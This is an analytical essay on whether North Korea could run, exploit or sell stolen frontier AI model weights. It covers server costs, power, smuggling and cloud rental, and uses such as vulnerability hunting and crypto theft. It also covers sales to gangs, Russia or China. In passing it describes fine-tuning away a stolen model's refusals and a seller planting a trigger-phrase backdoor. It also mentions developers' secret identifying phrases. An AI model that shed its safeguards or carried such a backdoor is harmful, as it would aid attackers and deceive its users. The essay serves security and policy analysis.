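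Running 300 agents would take an extra 2.1 terabytes with the first design and 15 terabytes with the second. The table uses a price of $350,000 per server, based on the usual range of $300,000 to $400,000, then doubles it to allow for a smuggler's markup. Nvidia rates its own version of the server at about 10 kilowatts maximum, and the table uses 15 kilowatts to cover cooling and networking.

| What the regime wants to run | Servers | Accelerators | Ordinary price | Smuggled price | Power |
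|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model squeezed to half a byte per weight, for a few agents | 1 | 8 | $350,000 | $700,000 | 15 kW |
| The full model, for 4 to 28 agents | 2 | 16 | $700,000 | $1.4 million | 30 kW |
| 300 agents, thrifty design | 4 | 32 | $1.4 million | $2.8 million | 60 kW |
| 300 agents, memory-hungry design | 16 | 128 | $5.6 million | $11.2 million | 240 kW |

The agents would run at a useful speed. An H200 takes about three hundredths of a second to read its whole memory, and when the memory is full, it has to read roughly all of it for each new token. This limits each agent to about 34 tokens a second, and a real system might manage half of that. At 15 tokens a second, 300 agents would produce about 390 million tokens a day.

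A bigger model would raise the minimum number of servers. One with 5 trillion parameters would need five before it could run many agents. Storing the weights in fewer bits would lower the minimum but somewhat reduce the model's quality.

The regime could afford any option in the table. The most expensive costs about 0.3 percent of the $3.4 billion that nobody stopped after the Binance theft. That is also close to RAND's $10 million ceiling for a single OC4 operation, so running the model might cost about as much as stealing it.

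North Korea could probably supply enough electricity to run a stolen model, despite its blackouts. Sixteen servers running all year would use about 2.1 gigawatt-hours. South Korean estimates of the North's annual generation have been around 25 terawatt-hours, more than 10,000 times as much. The public grid may not provide the steady supply the servers need, but a large diesel generator could provide the required 240 kilowatts. Power shortages matter much more for training, which can take thousands of times as many chips.

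### The computers researchers have found

Press reports about "banned Nvidia GPUs" make North Korea sound better equipped than the original research does. Patrick reported that Pyongyang was using a card called the GeForce RTX 2700 for AI, a claim that comes from a November 2025 study by the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a South Korean state think tank. Nvidia has never sold a card with that name. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026), which also relays INSS's findings, lists the card as the RTX 2070, so "2700" is probably a misprint. It also lists Nvidia's Tesla P100 and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820.

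The RTX 2070 is a gaming card from 2018 and counts as banned because US rules prohibit its export to North Korea. The P100 is a data-centre accelerator from 2016, and the Snapdragon 820 is a phone chip. Just holding the 2-terabyte model's weights in memory would take 250 RTX 2070s, with 8 gigabytes each, or 125 P100s, with 16 gigabytes each. The model would also run very slowly across so many old cards, because they would have to pass intermediate results to one another for every token.

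Patrick's headline linked the cards to cryptocurrency theft. The North Korean studies that INSS examined were about recognising faces, tracking several moving objects, synthesising speech and identifying accents. INSS only warned that such work could lead to theft.

Older reports describe similar shortages. Daily NK found that researchers working on licence plate recognition had apparently run deep learning on ordinary processors because they lacked good graphics cards. Laboratories at Kim Il Sung University, one of the country's best, were using Nvidia's GTX 980, a 2014 card, when Nvidia was selling the RTX 3090. MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025) summarises INSS as finding that North Korea has worked since the late 1990s on lightweight algorithms for places with little power and data. This work is consistent with the country having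 capable researchers but poor hardware.

But academic papers are a biased source. A university team has no reason to mention what the Reconnaissance General Bureau owns, and good reason not to name a recently smuggled accelerator. The old cards show what ordinary researchers can get, and the hackers may have much better ones. *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략* (윤, 2025), a study of North Korea's cyber and AI strategy, finds that the state is developing both deliberately, but lists limited hardware, energy problems and a shortage of data caused by the country's closed network as structural constraints.

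### The people who would run it

North Korea has had a state institute for AI research since 2013. 38 North's *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) places it under the bureau that guides the information industry. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) counts 45 foreign universities and institutes that had published with North Korean partners, mainly Kim Il Sung University, the National Academy of Science and Kim Chaek University of Technology. Several Chinese universities fairly near the border were particularly active.

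The university has been interested in language models for some time. The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Ventures into AI* quotes the university's AI institute as aiming to use GPT technology "to even replace people's intellectual labor". In November 2026 North Korea showed what is apparently its first chatbot at an exhibition in Pyongyang. The News International's *North Korea unveils ‘Fountain of Wisdom’ AI chatbot with strict limits* (2026) says researchers at Kim Il Sung University built it with a Pyongyang software company. According to Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026), it answers science and technology questions in Korean and English.

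The chatbot is good evidence that some North Koreans can set up a language model with an interface, but much weaker evidence that they can train one, because the published accounts don't establish whether the team built the model from scratch or adapted an open-weight one. A demonstration at an exhibition could run on a single computer. Spreading a 2-terabyte model across 16 accelerators is harder, but free software automates much of that work, and a team that had built the chatbot could probably learn the rest. A proprietary model with an unusual design would take longer to get running.

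### Smuggling, renting or keeping the servers abroad

INSS found that North Korea gets controlled graphics cards through illicit networks in China and elsewhere. If so, it already has a route for smuggling hardware, though a server that weighs about 130 kilograms and costs as much as a house is much harder to move than a gaming card. The hackers would need only a few servers, and two would fit in a van.

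China is an obvious place to look for these chips. In November 2026, Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reported that Chinese research facilities were still acquiring advanced chips despite export controls. Later that month, *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* (Haslam, 2026) described racks of an even newer generation in a Chinese data centre. One kind of Blackwell rack joins 72 accelerators with about 13 terabytes of memory in total, enough for the illustrative model and more than 200 agents, even with the design that uses more memory.

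Neither report mentions North Korea. They show that a determined Chinese buyer can get the hardware, but a North Korean front company would still have to persuade one to sell. INSS's finding about graphics cards makes such a sale plausible, though no public report describes an H200 or a Blackwell chip in North Korea.

Renting accelerators abroad would avoid having to bring them into North Korea. hi-tech.ua's *North Korea is likely using artificial intelligence and cloud services* summarises the argument in 38 North's January 2024 study that sanctions had limited the country's own AI infrastructure, but that it could lease capacity from cloud providers. The study recommended that providers check their customers more carefully. At an assumed $3 per accelerator per hour, 16 accelerators would cost about $420,000 a year, and 128 about $3.4 million. North Koreans who pass job interviews under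 false names could presumably open cloud accounts the same way.

If North Korea ran a stolen model on rented servers, a provider that discovered who the customer was could shut them down, and an American provider might recognise the model as stolen. The regime could instead put its own servers in a building in China or Russia, where some of its hackers already operate and the power supply is better. NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* notes that North Korea's June 2024 agreement with Russia covers cooperation on AI, though agreeing to cooperate is much less than providing accelerators. Whoever controlled the building could copy the model. A North Korean spy agency might accept that risk for a model it had bought or downloaded, but a stolen frontier model would be harder to entrust to a neighbour.

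### Running the model is much easier than improving it

The thief would want to change the model at least a little, to remove its refusals. This takes little more hardware than running the model, because engineers can freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones. Retraining every weight in the usual way takes around 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 32 terabytes for the illustrative model, which would fill 29 of the servers.

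Building the next model would be much harder than running a stolen one. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Sixteen H200 servers, working at 40 percent of their rated speed, could do about 1.6 × 10²⁴ in a year, so they would need about 13 years to repeat that training. The regime would also need training data and know-how that the stolen file doesn't contain.

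North Korea's copy would therefore stay roughly as it was on the day of the theft while other people's models improved. It wouldn't get worse at finding software flaws or writing phishing emails, but free models would eventually do both equally well. From then on, the stolen copy would give the hackers nothing they couldn't get by downloading a free model.

### How soon free models catch up

Banerjee estimated that open-weight models were a couple of months behind the frontier, and Astral Codex Ten estimated about six. The estimates may differ partly because they compare models on different tasks. An open-weight model can match a frontier model on common tests and still be worse at the long, unsupervised tasks a hacker would want it for.

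If the gap runs from the day a developer releases its model, the thief's lead over free models is

months ahead = months until the model's release + months free models trail − months to copy the file and set it up

The thief's lead over hosted models ends sooner, when the developer or a rival starts selling access to an equally good model. The table assumes that setting up the stolen model takes two months.

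| When and how the thief takes it | Lead if free models trail by 6 months | Lead if they trail by 2 months | Lead over hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of release, copied quickly | 4 months | None | None |
| 3 months before release, copied quickly | 7 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| 3 months before release, copied at 1 megabit per second | 1 month | None | None |

A thief gains most by stealing an unreleased model and copying it quickly, so a company can remove most of the benefit by slowing the copying. A team that still has to buy its servers from smugglers may need more than two months to get the model running, which would shorten every lead further.

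The gap could also widen. Chris Meserole told Congress in June that foreign rivals use distillation on an industrial scale to speed up development of their own models, and that the copies lack the original's safeguards (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). He heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Those members would profit from rules against distillation, so he isn't a neutral witness. But if he is right, stopping distillation would slow the development of free models and make a stolen original more valuable.

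### What Kimsuky has already set up

Genians found programs for running models locally (Ollama, GPT4All and Msty) on a server that Kimsuky also used to control malware. The investigators found key files that Ollama creates when it first starts, so the group had run the program as well as downloading it. They also found the database that GPT4All creates when a user connects it to a collection of documents. Other files included a free model for speech recognition, components for building agents, and software for speeding up models on Nvidia cards.

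Genians thinks the group was comparing ways to run models locally and wanted to keep its documents away from outside AI companies. Genians found no large training datasets and no retrained models. Much of the study material was introductory, including a beginner's guide to machine learning and a blog post on extracting text from audio files. The company concluded that the operators were still learning to connect existing models to their tools.

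These are desktop programs, and nothing Genians describes would hold 2 terabytes. Kimsuky was probably using small models, so the finding is better evidence of demand for AI than of the capacity to run a large model. The findings also come from a single company, and AsiaOne's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026) noted that nobody could independently verify them.

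The Next Web presents the setup as a strategy for hiding from commercial providers. That is probably one of the motives, but the same operators also used ChatGPT. Genians recovered a question about switching off a reporting feature in Microsoft's antivirus program, which one operator had typed in Korean, run through Google Translate and pasted into ChatGPT. A group that badly wanted to hide from OpenAI would not have done this. The group seems to choose whichever model suits the task and keep sensitive documents on its own machines.

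### North Korean accounts on hosted models

In February 2025, *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use* (Jung, 2025) reported that OpenAI had banned accounts from North Korea shortly before a state propaganda outlet showed scholars learning about ChatGPT. Experts at a conference thought the regime was using such services to train hackers and for university research (*North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say*, Korea JoongAng Daily).

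North Korean hackers' use of AI has become more serious. In early 2024, according to The Jerusalem Post, South Korean intelligence had seen them use generative AI to look for targets but apparently not to carry out attacks. *Kimsuky APT43 analysis of the new PebbleDash AppleSeed toolset* reports that by May 2026 the security company Kaspersky was finding what looked like AI-written code in Kimsuky's malware. The same month, Google described Andariel's thousands of prompts about software flaws. Meserole told Congress that hackers linked to North Korea were among those who had used advanced AI agents at every stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to copying out data.

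Developers have banned some of these users, but the number of bans doesn't show how many users they miss, and a banned user can open another account. Hosted access is therefore unreliable but cheap for a hacker. It also improves whenever the developer releases a new model, while a stolen copy does not.

North Korean hackers can already avoid a provider's refusals and logs by using open-weight models, though these are less capable than frontier models. A frontier model's weights would be worth stealing only for work that is too hard for an open-weight model and that is too sensitive to run on a hosted model or prohibited by its provider.

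### Cryptocurrency heists

Most of the work in a heist doesn't fit that description. Free models can easily write a convincing job offer, build a fake developer's profile or translate a chat with an engineer, and none of these tasks looks obviously criminal to a provider. INSS's warning that AI will multiply the thefts is a forecast, and nobody has published a measurement of how much AI has increased the amount North Korea steals.

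The Binance theft, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, may be the best evidence available. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot*, notes that the hackers are thought to have used AI to help carry it out. They used models they could download or log in to, and there is no sign that they had stolen any.

At 2025's rate of about $2 billion a year, North Korea would steal about $1.17 billion during the seven-month lead in the table. To earn the $350 million that would justify taking hackers off exchanges in the starting case, a stolen model would have to raise that total by roughly 30 percent over what free and hosted models already make possible. That is the top of Recorded Future's range for the gain from AI as a whole. A 5 percent increase would bring in $58 million.

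### Finding unknown flaws in software

Vulnerability discovery is a better reason to steal a model. A more capable model is directly useful here, because defenders may not know about flaws that the best model finds and weaker ones miss. A search can also occupy hundreds of agents at once, each reading a different part of a program, and companies that host models are likely to block or report such a search.

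North Korea can already do much of this without stealing anything. Meserole cites researchers at the University of California, Berkeley who used GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in spring 2025 to find 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. If free models trail by six months, they reached that level around the end of 2025. Google's account of Andariel suggests the group got results from ordinary prompting.

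A stolen frontier model would find harder-to-find flaws, and some might let North Korea break into an exchange or a defence company that had fixed every flaw weaker models could detect. One such flaw could pay for all the hardware. But defenders are searching the same programs, and Anthropic and OpenAI have given trusted security teams early access to strong models so that they can fix flaws before attackers find them. A thief who stole one of these models would often be looking for flaws that defenders had already used it to fix.

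### Weapons research

The AI in North Korea's weapons has mostly been small enough to run inside them. Sokolin (2026), in *North Korea tests new high-precision AI-equipped torpedo*, reported that state media said the navy had fired such a torpedo in October, though KCNA published no pictures. A model that needs two servers would not fit in a torpedo.

A large model would be more useful to the engineers. They could use it to check calculations, write simulation software or explain foreign papers. This help may be more valuable in North Korea than elsewhere, because most people there can't use the global internet and have only a censored domestic network. A scientist who can't search the web gains a lot from a model trained on much of it. However, an open-weight model offers most of the same benefit, and the state could already put one on the domestic network. Fountain of Wisdom may be an attempt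 to do this.

North Korea already has designs and experienced staff for nuclear weapons and missiles, and its production depends more on uranium, machine tools and test sites than on advice. A stolen model is more worrying in fields where the country has less experience and developers block the most dangerous answers, such as biological weapons. With its refusals removed, the model could provide help that is blocked in hosted models and not yet available from free ones. Aschenbrenner's and Banerjee's concerns about misuse apply most directly here. No public evidence connects North Korea's interest in AI with such work, so the concern is about what the regime could do with a frontier model.

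### Surveillance at home

INSS warned that the research on tracking several people at once could grow into real-time surveillance if the state connected the technology to cameras or drones. This too is a job for small specialised models. Kimsuky already has the free speech-recognition software, which could turn recorded phone calls into text that an open-weight model can search.

The volume of messages is another reason against using a frontier model. A security service that wants to read millions of them needs a small model that runs on many modest machines. A frontier model would be useful for the few cases that deserve a closer look, but those could probably wait for an officer to read them.

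The regime probably would not want ordinary people to use an American model. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea unveils AI chatbot, but puts ideological control before innovation* (2026) reports that the country's chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom, bars political and social topics and displays a notice making users responsible for the consequences of malicious use. A stolen model could produce a great deal of information about the Kim family that North Koreans are not allowed to read. The state would have to limit its use to trusted hackers and scientists, or censor it before letting others use it.

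### If the unreleased models are far ahead

All of this assumes that free and hosted models stay fairly close to the best ones. If a developer had an unreleased model that was years ahead, the comparison would be a poor guide to the value of stealing it, because North Korea could not download or rent anything like it and might be able to use it to break into systems that no other model could.

In the one recent case with good figures, the lead was months. Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April 2026 with restricted access, scored 93 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The leading models at the start of the year had scored around 80. Meserole points out that an early 2025 forecast expected scores on this test to rise from roughly 60 to 87 percent in about a year. At that pace, a 13-point gain takes about six months, some of which had already passed by April. Scores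 can't go above 100, so the last points are probably harder to gain and the real lead may have been larger.

Rivals were also close behind. Anthropic published its results on 7 April, and by 30 April the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a complex simulated attack. If a developer shares a model with even a few partners, stealing access may be easier than stealing the weights, as the contractors' use of Mythos suggests.

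Anthropic chose to announce Mythos, however, so we can't use it to estimate how far ahead a model might be if its developer kept it entirely secret. If a developer held a model back for a year, a thief who took it early and copied it quickly would be 16 months ahead of free models by the same arithmetic. Defenders outside the company would have had no chance to fix the flaws it could find. The case for stealing such a model is much stronger than the case for stealing one already on sale.

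Such a model might also need more hardware. If its best results came from 10,000 agents working together, the memory-efficient design would need about 65 servers, which would cost $23 million at ordinary prices and use a megawatt of power. The design that uses more memory would need about 450 servers with 3,600 accelerators, at a cost of roughly $160 million. North Korea has the money, but an order of that size is much harder to hide than two servers. A smaller group of agents might still be good enough to rob an exchange.

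Pyongyang would also have to learn that the model existed and was good at something North Korea wanted before taking people off other work to steal it. Companies say the least about models they don't release. The hackers might find out by reading employees' messages, which they would probably have to do anyway to locate the weights.

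## Whether stolen weights could be sold, ransomed or passed to Russia or China

North Korea wouldn't need to run a stolen model if someone would pay enough for it. In the starting case, the weights would have to bring in about $350 million to match the cryptocurrency the hackers could have stolen instead. The regime could seek that money from the developer, criminals, customers who rent access, or another government. Whoever pays would have to believe the file is genuine, and the regime would have to collect the money despite sanctions. A stolen model is harder to sell than a missile in one respect, because the buyer can copy it and sell the copies.

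### Extorting the developer

A thief could easily prove to the developer that the stolen weights were real by sending a small sample for the developer to compare with its own copy.

North Korean hackers already use this kind of extortion. According to MSMT's October 2025 report, a group called Moonstone Sleet stole proprietary information from an American aerospace company in 2024 and demanded 100 bitcoins for its return, or about $6 million at late November 2026 prices. MSMT couldn't confirm which North Korean agency runs the group. A ransom would have to be about 6,000 bitcoins to match the starting case.

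It isn't clear what an AI company would get by paying a ransom. A hospital that pays hopes to get its computers working again, but a developer whose weights are stolen still has its model. The payment would only buy a promise not to publish or sell the stolen copy, and the developer couldn't check whether the thief had already done so. Paying in instalments would make the promise more believable, since the thief would lose the next payment by breaking it. A developer might pay instalments for a few months to protect an unreleased model, but each one would give investigators another chance to trace the money.

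US sanctions also forbid American companies from paying North Korea. The hackers could get around this by posing as a criminal gang. MSMT found that Moonstone Sleet has used ransomware from Qilin, a Russian gang that rents its tools to outsiders, since February 2025. Andariel has used ransomware from another gang, Play, which doesn't offer its tools openly, so Andariel and Play probably cooperate more closely. A developer that received a demand from "Qilin" might not know it was dealing with North Korea. But a demand for $350 million over a frontier model would draw far more FBI attention than an ordinary ransom demand.

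Extortion also makes it harder to profit from the weights in other ways, because it reveals the theft to the developer. The developer could then warn other companies and governments, watch for the model and release a better one sooner. A sensible thief would therefore sell the weights quietly before demanding a ransom. Developers can expect this, which gives them another reason not to pay.

### Selling the file to criminals

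There is good evidence that some North Korean hackers are willing to sell whatever they have stolen. MSMT reports that in 2024 they offered members of Stormous, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, data from NASA, the government of the United Arab Emirates, a Spanish healthcare group, an Austrian jet charter company and other victims. One of the sellers used an email alias linked to Moonstone Sleet's ransomware. MSMT calls this an attempted sale and doesn't report that Stormous bought anything. The mix of victims suggests that the hackers were trying to sell leftovers from other operations. A sale of stolen weights might start the same way, without a buyer lined up.

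North Korean hackers also have contacts with elite Russian-speaking groups and seem to prefer dealing with them directly and in private, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. The hackers buy access to networks that others have broken into, and pay for services such as money laundering and websites for selling stolen data.

But a gang would have trouble checking that a model was genuine. The seller could let the gang try the model through a chat window, but a fraudster could pass the questions to the developer's service and send back the answers. The gang would therefore want to see the model run on a computer with no internet connection. If the developer hadn't released the model, the gang would have nothing to compare it with, though it could still test whether the model found software flaws that free models missed.

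Copying would then limit the price. Thirty-five gangs paying $10 million each would raise the $350 million, but after the first few sales any buyer could resell a copy for less. North Korea would have to collect most of the money from the first buyer or sell to all of them at about the same time. Few gangs could pay hundreds of millions of dollars, and most could do nearly everything they wanted with a free model. Network access and stolen passwords are cheaper and lead to a ransom sooner.

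A gang that used the model privately would be hard to catch. The developer couldn't send test questions to the gang's copy, so it would have to recognise its model from the gang's phishing emails or malware.

North Korea could take payment in cryptocurrency, which it knows how to launder, but not all of its operatives know how. In March 2024, probable North Korean IT workers stole $62.5 million from a blockchain game called Munchables. MSMT reports that they cashed out $6,220 and returned the rest the next day, largely because the services they tried would move only tiny amounts at a time. They were good programmers but had no workable plan for getting the money out. A worker who unexpectedly got hold of model weights could be similarly stuck, with no easy way to find a buyer.

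### Renting out access to the model

The regime could keep the weights and charge criminals to use the model. Customers would never hold the weights, so they couldn't copy them. They could try the service before paying, and many small payments would be easier to launder than one large one.

The income would be small, though. The illustrative model in the previous section, running 300 agents, would produce about 390 million tokens a day. If customers used all of that capacity and paid an assumed $20 per million tokens, four times RAND's 2024 ceiling for the cost of producing them, revenue would be about $2.8 million a year. Renting the accelerators would cost about $840,000 a year with the memory-efficient design and $3.4 million with the other, which would lose money.

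Criminals might pay ten times as much for a model with no refusals and no company reading the logs. Each installation would then bring in about $28 million a year. To earn $350 million within a year, North Korea would need about a dozen installations, with roughly 400 to 1,600 accelerators in all, and enough criminal customers to use them at full capacity. Shorter sessions use less memory, so the same hardware could serve more customers. But the model would lose its lead over free ones within months, and customers would then have little reason to keep paying.

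A paid service is also the easiest of these schemes to detect. The developer could sign up under a false name and try the secret phrase it had trained into the model. North Korea could retrain the model to hide its origin, but it wouldn't know which phrase to remove. Once the developer recognised its model, it could press the hosting company to shut the service down.

### Selling to another government

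A government could pay more than a gang, keep the model on closed networks where the developer could never query it, and assign experts to test it. The handover would still be awkward, because whichever side pays or delivers first may get nothing in return. North Korea could deliver an encrypted file, demonstrate the model on a machine the buyer had inspected, and provide the key once it was paid. But the demonstration wouldn't prove that the file contained the same model, so the buyer would probably hold back some of the money until it had run its own copy.

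A buyer would also have to check whether North Korea had tampered with the model. Some model file formats can carry ordinary malicious code, which a careful engineer can remove. North Korea could also train the model to behave differently when a prompt contains a particular phrase, which is much harder to detect. The buyer also couldn't be sure of being the only one, since North Korea would keep a copy and could sell it again.

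Among stolen AI secrets, RAND has considered resale only for know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief without the means to use a stolen technique "might still transfer or sell the insight to a better-resourced actor". This argument is weaker for weights, because North Korea could buy a few servers, run the weights itself and get much of their value.

Weights are easier to sell than know-how in one respect, because the seller can show what a model does without handing over the file. Someone selling a secret training method can hardly prove that it works without revealing it, and then the buyer no longer has to pay.

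#### What North Korea has sold before

North Korea has sold much more dangerous things than a language model. It supplied Scud missiles to Iran and Syria, and in 2008 the US government said it had helped Syria build the nuclear reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. In 2002 the Spanish navy stopped a ship carrying 15 North Korean Scuds to Yemen, but the United States let it continue. Fortune (2023) reported that UN experts had also investigated an apparent export of North Korean military communications equipment to Ethiopia in June 2022, though Ethiopia had not answered their questions.

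So the danger of selling a model and the prospect of sanctions probably wouldn't stop Pyongyang. But buyers may be harder to find than they were for its missiles. Iran and Syria wanted weapons that few other countries would sell them, while a government that wants a language model can download a good one today. North Korea also made its missiles itself, so it could provide spare parts, engineers and improved versions. It would know little about a stolen model beyond what was in the file, and would have to steal from the developer again to offer an update.

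North Korea has some experience of collecting payment for forbidden goods. MSMT found that North Korean officials had used stablecoins in deals for military equipment and for raw materials such as copper. The organisations involved included the Korea Mining Development Trading Corporation, the country's main arms exporter. But issuers can freeze stablecoins, so $350 million of them would be a risky payment for a theft that the FBI was investigating. Payment in oil, weapons or technical help would avoid this problem, and Russia already provides North Korea with all three.

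### What Russia and North Korea already exchange

Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un signed a Treaty on Comprehensive Strategic Partnership in June 2024. It obliges each country to give the other military help against an invasion, and North Korea later used it to justify sending soldiers to Russia.

The fullest public account of the trade is MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025). One member government told MSMT that Russian ships carried as many as 9 million artillery shells and rockets from North Korea in 2024. The total is uncertain, as the Open Source Centre, a research group, estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million over a longer period. North Korea also sent at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024, and investigators have identified North Korean missiles from wreckage in Ukraine. It sent more than 11,000 soldiers late that year, a deployment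 both governments acknowledged in April 2025.

The cooperation has continued since. *All the Way With Moscow?* (Lim and Lee, 2026) cites an estimate that 16,000 North Korean troops have remained in Russia's Kursk region, where they guard the border and clear mines. Ukraine's president warned in August that up to 50,000 more might come, but nobody had corroborated a large movement of troops by then. A Ukrainian intelligence official said that month that a North Korean missile unit had begun deploying to western Russia, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about North Korean forces joining Russia's war against Ukraine* (2026).

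North Korea also supplies Russia with labour. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that 15,000 to 30,000 North Koreans were working in Russia at the end of 2025, some of them in factories that make military drones. Russia disguises workers as students by giving them student visas.

There is less evidence about what Russia provides in return, especially about the most advanced technology. Security Council Report's *November 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) reports South Korean suspicions of Russian help with long-range missiles and submarines.

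| What Russia may have provided | Evidence |
|---|---|
| At least one Pantsir, a vehicle that shoots down aircraft and drones | Information from one MSMT government |
| Jamming equipment and knowledge of how to operate it | Information from one MSMT government, which believes this rather than stating it as certain |
| Data on how North Korean missiles performed, which improved their guidance | Information from one MSMT government; press reports from Ukraine also describe better accuracy |
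| Refined oil above the UN limit, and banking services | MSMT's finding |
| Technology for the Hwasong-20, a new intercontinental missile | A South Korean official said Russian technology "may have contributed" |
| Help with submarines | South Korean officials think it likely |
| AI models or accelerators | No public report |

The missile data is the most useful comparison for a trade in model weights. It is information that Russia loses almost nothing by sharing and that North Korea could not easily have got elsewhere. Russia might give more such data for a stolen model even if it would never pay $350 million in cash. No exchange could freeze the transfer, and outsiders might not notice it among everything else the two countries trade.

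For comparison, MSMT estimates that each North Korean worker in Russia earns about $7,500 a year, most of which the regime takes. Together, these workers would earn between $113 million and $225 million a year. The starting price for the weights equals one and a half to three years of those wages, so the sale would be a large deal even for North Korea and Russia.

But North Korea already has shells, soldiers and workers that Russia clearly wants, so it doesn't need a stolen model to bargain with. A model might become more useful for bargaining after the war, when Russia needs less ammunition. Lim and Lee think that Pyongyang is trying to build a partnership that will outlast the fighting and bring it sophisticated technology. Abramson (2026), in *The Russia-North Korea Partnership*, considers the relationship purely transactional. If he is right, Moscow would take a useful stolen model but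 wouldn't overpay for it out of loyalty.

### Whether Russia would pay for a model

Russia has no frontier model of its own. *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that tests by the newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe found that most of the main Russian models are built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The exception, GigaChat from the state-run bank Sber, failed some fairly basic tasks.

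Russian developers seem to have adapted to the lack of a better model, although that lack looks like a reason to buy one. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that Russia concentrates on practical uses of American, European and Chinese open-weight models rather than competing for frontier AI. According to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*, T-Bank, a private bank with its own AI centre, says building on an existing model saves up to 90 percent of the cost of training one from scratch.

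Businesses are doing the same. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that Yandex's own models handled 54 percent of the tokens on its cloud platform in the first half of 2026. Qwen, DeepSeek and an open-weight OpenAI model handled another 42 percent on the platform, which is run by Russia's largest internet company. A stolen model would have to be much better than these to be worth paying for, and its buyer would have to hide where it came from. A new Russian law allows "national" models to include only open-source foreign components, so a company couldn't lawfully market a stolen American model as "national".

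The more likely customer is an intelligence service or the armed forces. They wouldn't have to sell anything to the public, and they could use a frontier model for some of the same purposes as North Korea's hackers, such as finding software flaws. But Russia has very capable state hackers. If its intelligence services were willing to pay hundreds of millions of dollars for an American model, they could spend part of that money trying to steal it themselves.

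#### Hardware and money

Russia is short of accelerators but has enough to run one model. Its smuggled imports have fallen from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, according to Novaya Gazeta's figures in bne IntelliNews. Even that many would be enough for the illustrative model, and Russia should still have many of the servers it imported earlier. Nvidia can reportedly use network delays to work out which country a chip is in and block those in Russia, but this shouldn't affect servers that an intelligence service keeps off the internet.

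Ordinary Russian companies are less well equipped. bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* reports that in one survey of Russian companies, the most common accelerator was Nvidia's A4000, which has 16 gigabytes of memory compared with the H200's 141. Sber hopes to use Chinese chips for GigaChat but has to compete for them with Chinese internet companies, according to Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model* (2026).

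These shortages matter more if the buyer wants to train the model further. Yandex trained one of its models starting from the weights of Qwen3-235B, and says this took about a tenth of the time that training from scratch would have taken. A buyer could start from a stolen frontier model in the same way, but the illustrative model is more than eight times as large as Qwen3-235B, so each step of further training would probably need much more hardware.

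bne IntelliNews estimates that Russian companies together have $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion to spend on AI hardware. A price of $350 million would be 14 to 23 percent of that, and $100 million would be 4 to 7 percent. The higher price seems a lot for a file that Russia could use only in secret and that free models might match within months. Russia would probably want a model at some price, but that price may be well below what North Korea's hackers could steal from crypto exchanges. Russia could make up the difference with missile data or air defences.

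### Limits to trust

Moscow also has good reason to be careful about a file from Pyongyang. North Korean hackers broke into the Russian missile designer NPO Mashinostroyeniya and, according to SecurityWeek, intercepted emails and stole data. UN experts, citing South Korean media, also reported that Lazarus had stolen satellite component blueprints from the Russian company Sputnix. Russia told the experts there was no clear evidence that North Korean hackers had targeted its weapons data. NK News' *Moscow says no clear proof North Korea stole Russian weapons data* quotes specialists who think Russia had little reason to admit a breach but might have complained in private.

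Russia allied with North Korea despite these intrusions. The NPO Mashinostroyeniya hack became public in August 2023, and North Korea began sending Russia ammunition the next month. So Russia would probably still negotiate with North Korea for a stolen model, but it would examine the file on an isolated machine and might insist on a low price.

No public case seems to show North Korea selling or giving hacked data to another government. The attempted sale to Stormous involved criminals, and the missile data came from the battlefield and went from Russia to North Korea. The closest case may be a leak of files from an alleged North Korean spy's computer. Ticong notes in *Hack of North Korean Spy's Computer Exposes 8.9 GB of Espionage Operations* that the spy used Google Translate to translate error messages into Chinese, which raises the possibility that North Korean and Chinese hackers work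 together. It could equally mean that the spy found Chinese tools convenient or read Chinese better than English.

The lack of public reports is weak evidence that North Korea has not traded stolen files with Russia or China, because both governments in an exchange would have every reason to hide it and no victim would see it happen. But investigators have documented North Korea's dealings with criminals, brokers and arms buyers in great detail. A regular trade in hacked data with Moscow or Beijing would probably have left some trace by now, though a single sale might not have.

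### Why China would buy from Pyongyang

China could make better use of a frontier model than Russia could, but it has less reason to buy one from North Korea. China already has strong models, many more hackers than North Korea, and companies that can copy some abilities of American models through distillation. If a model is already on sale to the public, buying its stolen weights might advance China by a few months in some tasks.

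An unreleased model would be more tempting, especially one that sped up AI research. A Chinese developer might pay more for it than Russia or any gang, because it has the engineers and chips to benefit from the model. But Chinese intelligence would presumably have been trying to steal the same model. North Korea would be useful only if it succeeded where China had failed, perhaps by placing an IT worker in the right company.

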